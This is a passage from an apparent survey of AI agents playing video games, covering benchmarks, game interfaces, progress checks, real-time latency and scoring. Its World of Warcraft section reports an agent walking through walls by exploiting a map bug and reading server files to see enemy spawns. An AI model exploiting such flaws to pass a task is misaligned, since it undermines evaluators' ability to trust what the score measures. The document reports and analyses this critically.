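| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 250,000 example moves | 0.447 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 120,000 example moves | 0.354 |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 0.309 |
| PPO | 2 million steps per task and level | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | None | 0.228 |

The fine-tuned model also led in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. GPT-5 mini led in generalisation, where the agent has to work out a rule from a few examples or adapt when the game changes, scoring 0.437 to the fine-tuned model's 0.350. PPO led in the multi-agent tasks with 0.432. The other agents in those tasks follow fixed scripts, which PPO may be able to learn in 2 million steps of practice, so its advantage might shrink against opponents that also adapt.

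PPO relied heavily on extra rewards that the designer added for intermediate progress. After 500,000 steps, it scored 0.226 with these rewards but only 0.074 when the reward came at the end. A language-model agent doesn't need them because it can read the goal in its instructions.

The language models were just as sensitive to how the harness presented the task. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to answer immediately and 0.228 when it could reason first. Its score fell to 0.181 when the grid was described in prose instead of drawn as a map of characters, where "^" might mark the agent and "G" the goal. Berseth suggests that a compact map makes spatial reasoning easier. After fine-tuning on the larger set, the model no longer benefited from reasoning, scoring 0.447 without it and 0.444 with it. It now chose moves directly from its observations, much as a PPO network does.

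These results don't settle which kind of agent is better. PPO had to interpret images but saw the last four frames, while the language models read an exact map but saw only the current observation. Berseth could afford only the cheaper commercial models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three failed every hard episode of five reasoning tasks, including the light-switching puzzle Lights Out. Berseth takes this as a limit of what prompting can achieve, but results from three cheaper models are weak evidence for such a general claim.

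### Skills written as code

A language-model agent can improve without any change to its weights if it saves what it learns as programs. Voyager did this in Minecraft in 2023. Its language model wrote a short program for each task, such as making a tool, and Voyager stored the programs that worked in a library, where later programs could call them. Voyager also kept choosing new goals for itself, so the library grew as it explored.

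Cupiał and colleagues measured how much a skill library helps, using one that people built in advance. It contains 78 NetHack skills, such as exploring a level, fighting a nearby monster or leaving a shop. The model picks a skill, and ordinary code carries out the individual moves until the skill finishes or something unexpected happens, such as an injury. Across the 14 models tested, average progress on BALROG's scale rose from 0.69% with basic commands to 1.98% with skills. The cost per game fell from $4.35 to $0.59 because the agent called the language model about a fifth as often.

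A skill library can't cover every situation. In one game, GPT-5 entered a vault and a guard demanded that it drop its gold, but the library had no skill for that. After several useless calls, the agent used basic commands to drop the gold and walk out, then returned to its exploration skill. It could do this only because that version of the harness offered both skills and basic commands. Across the 14 models, agents with both options made 95% as much progress as those with skills alone, at a little over twice the cost.

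### Language models that train in games

Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small language models in NetHack with PPO, using the change in game score as the reward. Training took Qwen3.5-4B from an average depth of 1.17 dungeon levels to 1.54 with basic commands, and from 2.45 to 5.51 with skills. The comparison favored the agent with skills because one skill can cover many moves, so the agent could see more of the game in the same number of decisions. Still, even the untrained model with skills got deeper than the trained model without them, though it earned fewer points.

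Both models went through reinforcement learning in the game used to score them, so they are language-model agents and reward-trained agents at the same time. Several larger projects also train language models to play, mostly with the keyboard and mouse controls that people use:

- DeepMind built SIMA 2 on its Gemini model. It learned to control characters in several virtual worlds by imitating recorded human play. It then practised on its own, with Gemini setting tasks and estimating how well it had done.
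- Lumine learned from annotated recordings of play, which taught it to control the game, follow instructions and reason. Its main training ground was the adventure game Genshin Impact.
- Game-TARS learned keyboard and mouse actions together with reasoning, but it reasons only at some steps. This saves time in games where most moments need no thought.

Zhou and colleagues object that Lumine and Game-TARS still depend heavily on software made for particular games. Their own agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, plays nine browser games, including Pac-Man and Temple Run 2, from screenshots and the state of the keyboard and mouse. They first tried to collect training examples with a model about 100 times larger, but it succeeded in only 16% of its attempts and never in three of the games. They then wrote a simple program for each game that reads its internal variables, and these programs succeeded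 93% of the time. The games are therefore fairly easy for a player that knows exactly where everything is, but the language models had to work that out from pictures and press the right key at the right moment.

Timing also caused a problem in training. The agent chooses an action every 50 milliseconds of game time, and in 93.2% of the recorded steps the right choice was to leave the controls alone. A model that gave every step equal weight would mostly learn to wait. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the key presses and to the moments just before and after them. They also trained the model to write its action before its reasons. During play the harness stops the model once it has written the action, so the reasons help it learn without delaying its actions in the game.

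In the last stage, the agent played by itself while the expert program judged each move. This avoided the long wait for a first reward that hindered DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. The finished agent succeeded in 57.8% of episodes, about 40 percentage points more than the strongest untrained open model. But it had practised in all nine games, so its score is as poor a guide to performance in a tenth game as DQN's Breakout score is to its performance in Pong.

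### General and narrow agents

Researchers often describe reward-trained agents as narrow and language-model agents as general. This is true of DQN, which needed a separate network for each of 49 games, and of GPT-5 mini, which played all 37 Agentick tasks with the same weights. A general agent can also attempt games it could not have practised. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

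A specialist can still be much stronger in its own game. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players, whereas Swerdlow found that no language model played the older Brood War beyond a beginner's level. This is partly because the models decide slowly and the game continues while they think. In games that wait for the player, general agents are catching up fast. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models could barely win that card game a few months earlier but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

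The contrast doesn't hold for language models that have been trained in the game. Agentick's fine-tuned Qwen beat GPT-5 mini overall but lost to it in generalisation, as one would expect of a specialist. To interpret a score, readers therefore need to know whether the model was trained in that game, and they can't tell from the label "language-model agent".

An agent with fixed weights can be narrow too, if its harness contains a lot of knowledge about one game. The 78 NetHack skills, which people wrote, would be useless in Breakout. GPT-6 Astra's winning NetHack harness is harder to classify because it was also made for a single game, but the model built it, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code.

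## Connecting an agent to a game: observations, controls and progress checks

The way an agent connects to a game partly determines which abilities the game tests. An agent that receives the coordinates of every enemy doesn't have to see them, and an agent with a command such as "go to the door" doesn't have to steer. The tester also needs a connection to the game, to start each episode from the same point and check whether the agent succeeded.

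### Four ways into a game

A game made for people produces pictures and sound and responds to button presses. Researchers have four main ways to let a program play one.

An emulator is software that imitates a console so that the console's games can run on an ordinary computer. The Atari platform used one. *PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an emulator to run Pokémon Legends: Z-A, a three-dimensional game set in a busy city.

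A plug-in runs inside the game or its engine and accepts commands from outside programs. StarCraft II's developer provided the game's API. For *GameWorld*, Ouyang and colleagues added JavaScript to each browser game to start and reset it and to report variables such as score, lives and position. Using a plug-in requires either the developer's help or a game whose code researchers can change.

A modified client replaces the program that an online player normally runs. The server still maintains the game world and applies the rules, but the new client reads the server's messages directly and doesn't have to draw anything. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses software of this kind, Mineflayer, to connect agents to Minecraft.

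The last method captures the screen and simulates a keyboard and mouse. It works with almost any game but gives the tester the least access. Cradle, a framework for game-playing agents, uses this method to play commercial games.

| Connection | What the tester can read | What the tester can control | How the tester resets the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | The screen and the console's memory, without labels | The console's buttons and usually its speed | Restores a saved state of the whole machine |
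| Plug-in | Named variables and often the screen | Any command the plug-in offers, often including pause | Calls a reset command |
| Modified client | The messages that the server sends to a player | Any command that a player's program can send | Needs control of the server, or a new character |
| Screen capture | The picture | Keyboard and mouse | Loads a saved game through the menus |

The agent and the tester can connect to the game in different ways. In PokeGym, the agent sees only the screen, while separate software reads the emulator's memory to check the agent's progress.

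### Games built for the test

Researchers who build their own game can choose how agents connect to it. For *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) made twelve games in Unreal Engine 5, a general-purpose game engine. Seven are for one player, three put two agents against each other and two require cooperation. The agent receives images and acts through a keyboard and mouse or a gamepad, while the engine supplies the variables used to calculate the score. In an obstacle race, for example, the score is the distance the agent covers divided by the length of the course.

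Models can also rely less on what they remember from training when a game is new. Lin and colleagues showed a Gemini model screenshots of their new games and of the twelve games in Orak. It recognised all of Orak's games and none of the new ones, though it could still work out the rules of half the new games from the screenshots.

GPT-5.5 had the highest average score in four of the seven solo games. It completed 72% of the tasks in an escape game but delivered only 25% of the target value in a game about preparing and delivering orders. It got 47% of the way through a side-view obstacle race and 13% through a three-dimensional one. The need to judge depth and control a camera may explain some of that gap, but the two races also differ in other ways. NitroGen, a specialised game-playing model trained on 40,000 hours of gameplay video, averaged no more than 12% in any solo game. These games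 run in real time, so slow decisions also lower the scores.

Four of the agents then played several more rounds. After each round, a language model analyzed their recorded games and rewrote their instructions. All four improved, though they usually peaked before the final round.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize replaced Unity with its own small engine, which runs at 1,000 frames per second or more. The games are simple grids of coloured squares that change only when the player acts, so they barely need Unity's physics, lighting and three-dimensional graphics. At 1,000 frames per second, a program can play a million one-frame steps in about 17 minutes, compared with more than four and a half hours at 60 frames per second. The speed mainly helps people who check levels by automatic play or train agents on them.

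### One room, several tests

Suppose an agent stands in a room, facing north, with a locked door behind it. The key lies on the floor 3 metres to the east and 4 metres to the north. The agent has to fetch the key and open the door, and the difficulty depends on the connection:

- With the screen and a keyboard, the agent has to recognise the key, judge its direction and distance, hold the turn button for the right length of time, walk, and correct its course if it drifts.
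- With coordinates, it can calculate the route. It should turn about 37 degrees to the right and walk √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. The task no longer requires vision.
- With named moves such as "go to the key" and "go to the door", ordinary code handles the route as well. The agent only has to work out that it needs the key first.
- With written code, it can cover the whole task in one decision, by writing a program that fetches the key, returns and opens the door. But if a guard walks in halfway through, the program carries on unless the agent thought to include a check.

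Coordinates can also make the task harder. If a low wall stands between the agent and the key, a person looking at the screen sees it immediately, but an agent given only the positions of the key and the door would walk into it. The form of the text matters too, as Agentick's comparison of drawn maps with prose descriptions showed.

### Text and pictures

Orak shows how much a model's score can depend on the form of its observations. It covers 12 commercial games, including Street Fighter III and Slay the Spire, and connects language models to them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call outside software. Each game offers the same basic services, such as returning the current state or carrying out an action.

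The actions available to an agent vary a lot between games. In Super Mario, the character runs to the right automatically and the model only chooses how high to jump. In Stardew Valley, a farming game, one action can be a whole activity, such as watering or selling crops. An agent in Pokémon Red can press individual buttons or call higher-level tools, and an agent in Minecraft writes JavaScript. Scores in these games therefore reflect different mixes of skills.

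In the main test, 15 models read the state of each game as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average rank, 3.5, followed by GPT-5 and GPT-4o at 3.6. Park and colleagues had chosen the harness that worked best with GPT-4o for each game, which may have helped that model. GPT-5 scored 92.3 out of 100 in Stardew Valley, where three human novices averaged 69.8, but in Super Mario the novices all scored 100 and the best model averaged 38.0.

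Park and colleagues then compared text with images in five games where a screenshot contains everything in the text description. These are the average scores of two of the models:

| Game | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, image | GPT-4o, both | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stardew Valley | 81.4 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 59.2 | 7.6 | 60.0 |
| Baba Is You | 20.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 73.3 | 20.0 | 86.7 |
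| Super Mario | 34.1 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 38.0 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
| Street Fighter III | 29.7 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 2048 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

GPT-4o earned nothing in Stardew Valley when given only images. The information was on the screen, so the model must have failed to extract or use it. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because each average covers only 3 to 20 attempts and scores varied widely between attempts. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

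PokeGym, which has results for newer models, contains 114 tasks in which the agent has to reach a place, interact with something or find a target. At each step the agent receives four images: the current view ahead, the previous one, and views to the left and right. It never receives coordinates or any other value from the game's memory. It replies with up to three commands, such as "move forward" or "press A", and has at most 360 steps.

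Without any practice, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 37.2% of attempts and the later GPT-6.1 Sol in 60.5%. With GPT-5.4, the character stayed where it was in 13.5% of the steps that included a movement command, compared with 31.2% with the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Zhang and colleagues found that agents sometimes mistook open ground behind a barrier for a route. An agent with a map of the walkable ground would be unlikely to make this mistake.

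Zhang and colleagues also built GraphEvo, a system that changes the agent's set-up over ten rounds at the same task. A language model studies earlier attempts and revises the image processing (such as cropping or brightening), the written strategy and a set of ready-made action sequences. This raised GPT-5.4's success rate to 60.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol's to 78.6%. When GraphEvo could not adjust the images, GPT-5.4 reached only 39.8%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision is the main bottleneck. Vision clearly matters, but this comparison probably exaggerates how much. GPT-5.4 reached 43.9% when only the written strategy could change, so the effects of the three parts don't simply add up.

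### Raw controls and named moves

GameWorld gives every agent a screenshot as its observation and compares two ways of acting. A *computer-use agent* chooses key presses and mouse movements, including the exact point on the screen to click. A *generalist agent* picks a named move from a list, such as "jump" or "move left", and fixed code converts it into a key press or mouse action. In some games, a named move can refer to a square on the board, and the code finds that square's position on the screen.

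Both kinds of agent get one action per step and at most 100 actions per task. The game pauses while the model generates its next action. Progress runs from 0% at the starting score to 100% at the target, and a task counts as a success only if the agent reaches the target.

| Player | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Practised human | 82.6% | 77.1% |
| Novice human | 64.1% | 55.3% |
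| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, named moves | 41.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.2, named moves | 40.6% | 20.6% |
| Seed-1.8, keyboard and mouse | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, keyboard and mouse | 38.3% | 19.4% |

Each human row records only one person's results, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but even the novice completed more than twice as many tasks as the best model. The models did relatively well in puzzles with clear rules and in games that require quick reactions, where the pause gave them time to choose an action. They did worst in open-ended games, such as running a shop, and in very simple games that depend on timing.

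Five models played through both interfaces and made almost the same progress with each. The largest gap was 1.8 percentage points, for Qwen3-VL-Plus, which reached 33.6% with raw controls and 35.4% with named moves. Ouyang and colleagues also ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of two other models. The average progress for a given model and interface had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1 points across runs, so a 1.8-point gap is weak evidence that either interface is easier.

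Named moves may still help. GameWorld's are mostly new names for single key presses, and its rules forbid commands that combine several decisions. "Move left" saves the agent from remembering which key to press, but the agent must still find its way around obstacles. A command such as "go to the door" would handle that navigation, as the NetHack skills did in the previous section.

Badly formed replies explain little of the models' poor performance. In most pairings of model and interface, fewer than 0.1% of the proposed actions were invalid. The main exception was GLM-4.6V, with 8.3% of its actions invalid, usually because it failed to produce a usable command.

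### Checking progress

The most precise way to check progress is to read the game's state. GameWorld's plug-in reports 233 variables across its 34 games, and after every action the test software compares the relevant ones with the target. If the task is to collect ten coins, the software reads the coin counter.

PokeGym has no such plug-in, so its developers had to find the variables in the emulator's memory. They located the name of the current map, checked that the numbers stored a fixed distance away matched the player's known position, and recorded the pattern of data around them. At the start of each episode, a scanner searches the memory for that pattern to locate the task's variables. The scanner found the right variables on its first attempt in all 100 runs on each of five combinations of operating system, emulator and game version.

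This shows that the scanner reads values correctly, but a tester can still choose values that are poor measures of progress. In OmniGameArena's one-on-one combat game, the agent is supposed to defeat its opponent, but its progress score is its own remaining health. An agent that stayed out of reach would score as well as one that won without losing any health. GameWorld has a milder version of the problem. When an agent loses all its lives, the game restarts and the agent keeps its best progress so far, so the final score doesn't show whether it could have held that position.

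A tester who can't read the game's state can compare the screen with images of known milestones, such as the entrance to the second level, or use text recognition to read the score. Ouyang and colleagues count VideoGameBench among the benchmarks that rely on such heuristics. Image comparison can miss a real success if the camera points another way or a message covers the scene. It can also report a false success if, for example, the game's opening film shows a later level. Text recognition can misread the score, for example by mistaking a 3 for an 8.

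In the third method, another model judges progress. FlashAdventure, a benchmark of 34 adventure games, uses a computer-use agent to check whether the player has reached each milestone, and GameVerse uses models that read images to estimate progress. A judge can assess results that no variable records, such as whether a pile of blocks in Minecraft looks like a house. But it may misread a scene in the same way as the player. For example, a judge that also mistakes the ground behind a barrier for a route could decide that a character standing at the barrier has arrived. The judge may also give a different verdict if the tester asks again.

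Ouyang and colleagues prefer reading the game's state because the other two methods add noise, although they don't measure how often those methods go wrong. Reading the state is better for goals that the game records, provided someone checks what each variable means. For other goals, testers can compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human verdicts.

### Playing World of Warcraft without the screen

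In October 2026, *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had cleared the orc starting zone in World of Warcraft in 40 minutes, without dying and without seeing any images of the game. World of Warcraft is an online role-playing game in which players complete quests, fight monsters and improve their equipment.

According to 林 (2026), in *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區*, the agent used agent-wow, an open-source client, to connect to a private server that reproduces an older version of the game. It had three substitutes for the screen:

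1. It wrote software that recognised 28 kinds of message from the server and used them to build its own model of the surrounding world.
2. It read the server's database files, which list who gives each quest, which items to deliver and where enemies appear.
3. It found that its tools could not plan a route, so it wrote a helper program that loaded the server's map of walkable ground and calculated paths between two points.

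*GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (克雷西, 2026) reports that the agent used this information to follow the quests in order, sell items it didn't need and switch to better weapons when it found them. Before entering the last cave, it visited a trainer to learn new skills and accepted two quests that it could complete in one trip, although its instructions had suggested neither step. It also walked through walls in several places, because the map marked the ground there as walkable and the game didn't block it. The developer called this a kind of bug exploitation.

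Whether this counts as playing the game depends on which of the three substitutes one accepts. The server's messages are the easiest to defend because a normal client also receives them and draws the picture from them. The agent therefore had much the same information as a player's computer, in a form better suited to a program. The database is harder to defend because it reveals where enemies will appear before the agent has been there. The developer compares this to spending hours on Wowhead, a website of World of Warcraft guides, except that the agent went straight to the original files. The comparison is fair for many of the facts, which players do look up, but most people in the starting zone don't arrive with a complete list. The route planner removed much of the remaining difficulty, as "go to the key" did in the room.

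The agent still had to choose its goals, manage its equipment and prepare for fights. It also had to understand a complicated system and write the missing tools, which most players never do. The run is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can complete a long series of tasks by writing code, at least once and in a beginner zone. It is not evidence that the model could find the same cave by looking at the screen, and the run's 40 minutes can't be compared with a human player's time.

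Other tests have different rules. PokeGym would exclude all three substitutes, since its agents may use only images. In Orak, the server's messages would be an ordinary observation, since agents there normally read the game state as text.

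## When the game does not wait for the agent

Latency is the time between asking a model for an action and receiving it. It doesn't matter in NetHack, which waits for the player, or in GameWorld, whose software pauses the game while the model decides. Most action games keep running, so an agent that takes several seconds to decide may die before its action arrives.

### Two ways to run the loop

In the standard loop, the game is paused between calls to the environment's step command. If several agents play together, the game waits for the slowest one.

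In an asynchronous loop, the game and each agent run in separate threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, connect the threads through two small stores called buffers, one for the latest observation and one for the agent's latest action. With a step of 40 milliseconds, the two threads work like this:

```
Game thread, every 40 ms until the episode ends:
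    if the action buffer holds an action:
        use it and empty the buffer
    otherwise:
        use the default action
    advance the game by one step
    put the new observation in the observation buffer

Agent thread, over and over until the episode ends:
    read the latest observation
    ask the model for an action
    put the action in the action buffer
```

The default action in ROAR is to do nothing, so a character stands still while its model thinks.

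A model that takes 3.2 seconds per decision, about the median for Gemini 3.1 Pro in ROAR, misses 80 steps during each decision if steps last 40 milliseconds, or about 13 if they last 250 milliseconds. It can make about 94 decisions in a five-minute episode. If each action lasts one step, the character is active for less than 4 seconds of the episode with 40-millisecond steps and about 23 seconds with 250-millisecond steps.

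In both cases, the model reacts to a picture that is 3.2 seconds old, so the shorter step hurts performance only because each action lasts less time. A different default, such as repeating the last action, would keep the character moving, though possibly into a wall. Scores from an asynchronous test therefore depend on both the default action and the model's speed.

### Four levels of a shooting game

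ROAR is a small three-dimensional shooting game made in Unity. It has four levels, each with a five-minute limit and a score from 0 to 1:

- In the cooperative level, four agents collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. The score depends mainly on the share of coins they collect.
- In the competitive level, four agents fight one another as a toxic zone closes in. Defeated opponents provide three quarters of the score and survival time the rest.
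- The mixed level has two teams of two, with similar scoring.
- The single-agent level is the coin task for one agent in a smaller arena.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 through their companies' servers, and two small open models, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B, on a local GPU. Each model received a picture and a text description of the game and could not communicate with its teammates. In the two coin levels, each model played with 20 seeds. In the other two levels, the models competed in tournaments with five seeds for each arrangement of players.

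Thinking mode was off for every model, so the test doesn't measure how well they would play with full reasoning. Full reasoning would probably improve their decisions but make them even slower.

A follow-up test added larger open models, including Qwen-3.5 27B, and a bot that follows simple hand-written rules. The bot decides almost instantly, but like the models, it has to aim by turning step by step.

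| Player and level | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cooperative | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single-agent | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, competitive | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4, cooperative | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B, cooperative | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Scripted bot, cooperative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In the cooperative level, Gemini scored more than twice as much as the bot when the game waited for it, but less than half as much as the bot with 250-millisecond steps. It also fell behind Qwen-3.5 27B, which had a median latency of about 0.2 seconds.

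Wang and colleagues attribute the large drop in the cooperative level partly to the need to coordinate with teammates. Gemini also lost most of its score when it played alone, so acting late and rarely probably explains more of the drop than teamwork does. In the game with 40-millisecond steps, its shooting accuracy fell from 82% to 23%, and the share of turret lock-ons that ended in a hit on it rose from 31% to 89%.

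The competitive scores are harder to interpret because a player's opponents slow down too. The two smallest models scored slightly higher in real time, but they reached only 0.10 to 0.12, about what random play earned in the follow-up tournament.

To test whether latency caused the losses, Wang and colleagues added delays to Qwen-3.5 27B, using 250-millisecond steps. Its cooperative score fell from 0.18 to 0.09 with one second of added delay and to 0.02 with three. The model was the same throughout, so the delay must account for the difference.

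### When better decisions arrive too late

Wang and colleagues also tried two ways of improving decisions in the cooperative level. In one, a single model saw all four agents' observations and chose all their actions. This helped Gemini when the game waited for it, but raised its median latency from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. The benefit was much smaller with 250-millisecond steps and disappeared with 40-millisecond steps.

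The other was a harness with memory and several rounds of reasoning before each action, which raised Gemini's latency to 5.9 seconds. The harness improved Gemini's play when the game waited, helped only marginally with 250-millisecond steps, and made it worse with 40-millisecond steps. Qwen-3.5 9B, whose latency rose only from 0.10 to 0.19 seconds, still benefited with 250-millisecond steps, but its score went from 0.00 to just 0.05.

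Some games are much less sensitive to delay. Wang and colleagues ran TeamCraft, a building environment, and TDW-Cook, a cooking environment, in the same asynchronous loop. With 40-millisecond steps, Gemini's success rate fell from 45% to 40% in TeamCraft, a difference of one run in 20, and stayed at 55% in TDW-Cook. In ROAR's cooperative level, the rate fell from 70% to 5%.

### From VideoGameBench to newer models

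Pausing a game helps a model little if it can't play the game. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II and Kirby's Dream Land. The models received only the screen and basic instructions, and the games kept running while the models decided what to do. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed an average of 0.48% of each game.

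A version called VideoGameBench Lite pauses three of the games during each decision, and the same two models completed 1.6% of it. This is about three times their 0.48% on the full benchmark only because the same checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land, is averaged over three games instead of ten. Only GPT-4o reached a checkpoint with the pause that it had missed without it. Zhang and colleagues found more progress in the paused games when they graded the runs by hand, but no model got beyond the opening of any game. The models also misread the screen. In Doom II, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead.

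Newer models do much better when they have time to think, as Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, found with 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as bidding in a live auction. They used three clocks:

- The *wall clock* advances the task by the time the model actually takes.
- The *paused clock* stops the task during each decision.
- The *token clock* charges one second of task time for every 64 tokens the model writes, including its reasoning. A decision of 320 tokens costs 320 / 64 = 5 seconds, however fast the company's servers are.

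With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%.

More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock stopped while they reasoned. On the token clock, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. Models often fail to adjust their reasoning to the time available. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had 10 seconds to move, but it kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds.

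The best success rate among the 12 models tested in real time was 44%. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable, completing 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The agents also received only one screenshot per second, so they could miss brief events even when they decided quickly. In the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time, compared with 7.3% for people, who had to learn unfamiliar rules under time pressure.

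### Ways to reduce the delay

The simplest remedy for slow responses is a smaller, faster model. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) reports that agents with 20% shorter response times consistently beat slower ones in the fighting game Street Fighter. Small models could choose effective moves with help from examples written for each character.

But speed can't make up for poor decisions. Jev 1.13, a model built for quick decisions, answered in under a second in Realtime-Bench but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) shows the trade-off outside games, in a test where models must update a decision as new text arrives. Turning off reasoning made two models, Terra and Luna, about a second faster. Terra kept 81.9% accuracy without time pressure, and its timed score rose to 55.5%. Luna's untimed accuracy dropped by 46.4 percentage points, and its timed score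 fell to 30.9%.

An agent can also choose several actions in one decision and carry them out while the model works on the next. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a robot-control model that produces 12 actions per decision in one set of simulated tasks and 50 in another. The model can make 32 decisions a second on a consumer graphics card, although that figure excludes the time needed to deliver images and send commands.

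The world may change before the agent finishes its plan. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) includes simulated robot tasks in which the target moves at 6 centimetres per second, even while the robot waits for its model. A plan based on the target's position one second ago would miss by 6 centimetres unless it allowed for the movement.

Another solution is to let the agent interrupt its plan. In *DrivingBench* (2026), language models drive a real Toyota Corolla with timed motion commands, and a new command can replace one that is still running. Letting a command run out causes delays because the steering responds slowly when the car is stationary. The wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change from rest, versus 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling. Even so, two of the four models never replaced a running command.

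A slow planner can also work alongside a fast controller. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) proposes AgileThinker, which runs two language models in parallel. One reasons at length about a multi-step plan. The other chooses each action within a strict time limit, using the latest observation and whatever the planner has written so far, so it can dodge an obstacle before the plan is complete. In ROAR, Gemini made much better decisions than the scripted bot when it had time, but the bot was much better in real time, which suggests why combining a slow planner with a fast controller could work.

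Finally, developers can train a model on recorded play so that it chooses actions directly from what is on the screen. Lumine, Game-TARS and NitroGen all learned at least partly this way. There is better evidence that these models are fast than that they play new games well, since NitroGen did poorly in OmniGameArena's real-time games.

Zhou and colleagues trained a browser-game agent on recordings of scripted experts. During play it writes only its actions, which made up 1.4% of the text it learned to write, and this can save a lot of time. But the game paused for each decision, so the agent's success rate doesn't show that it can keep up with a running game.

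Training a model on the game can also help. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-4 E4B with reinforcement learning in the paused version of ROAR's single-agent level. The model's score with 250-millisecond steps rose from 0.00 to 0.14, and its latency barely changed.

### Whether a test should pause

The main argument for pausing is that it separates the quality of a decision from its speed. If an agent falls off a platform in a running game, the tester can't easily tell whether it chose the wrong move or chose the right one too late. Ouyang and colleagues pause GameWorld for this reason. A paused test is also easier to repeat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that network conditions and server load affect the latency of commercial models, so the same model might score lower on a busy day. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem because its games are turn-based.

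The argument against pausing is that many of the tasks people want agents to do involve situations that keep changing while the agent decides. In DrivingBench, the median time before a model issued its next motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. Astra's car typically travelled about 4 metres between the last picture the model received and the moment its command took effect. This danger would not show up in a paused test. Pausing can also rank models in the wrong order for such a task, as it does with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen-3.5 27B in ROAR's cooperative level.

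Running a game both live and paused is the best way to measure how latency affects an agent's performance, but the comparison has to be fair. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) offers the same minigames in both versions. In the paused version, the game runs for 80 to 800 milliseconds between decisions and gives the agent three to six frames from that period, so it can still see how things move.

Qwen3-VL-235B, using keyboard and mouse, made more progress in GameWorld's unpaused variant (33.2%) than in the paused version (31.4%), even though it took 6.2 seconds per step. This doesn't mean that real-time play was easier, because the game continued during each decision and the unpaused run therefore covered more game time. Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly.

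The token clock is a useful compromise for comparing how well models manage the length of their reasoning, because longer reasoning uses more game time regardless of server speed. But each token uses as much game time for a small model as for a large one, even if the small model writes several times faster, which removes an advantage the small model would have in a real game.

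## How play is turned into a score

In October 2026, four agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon, the final boss of Minecraft, after 27 hours and 14 minutes (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026). They started in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty and died 605 times between them before they won. This run would get full marks if the score counted finished games, but it would do worse if the score counted deaths, because one of the four agents died every 2.7 minutes on average.

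### Finishing, and getting part of the way

Completion is the easiest result to understand, but it can't distinguish between agents that all fail or all finish. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft run that got further than any other AI system had at the time, but didn't finish. Scored only on completion, GPT-6 Astra would get the same result as an agent that never left its starting point.

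Testers therefore often list milestones and report the share that the agent reached. This gives credit for partial progress, but equal steps on the list can be very unequal in the game. Faldor and colleagues list thirteen steps between starting with bare hands and killing the dragon. These are some of the times at which their team got there:

| Step | Time | Share of steps reached | Share of total time used |
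|---|---|---|---|
| Iron tools | 0 h 14 min | 2 of 13 (15%) | 1% |
| Blaze rods, from a monster in the Nether | 4 h 17 min | 8 of 13 (62%) | 16% |
| Arrival in the End, where the dragon lives | 13 h 33 min | 11 of 13 (85%) | 50% |
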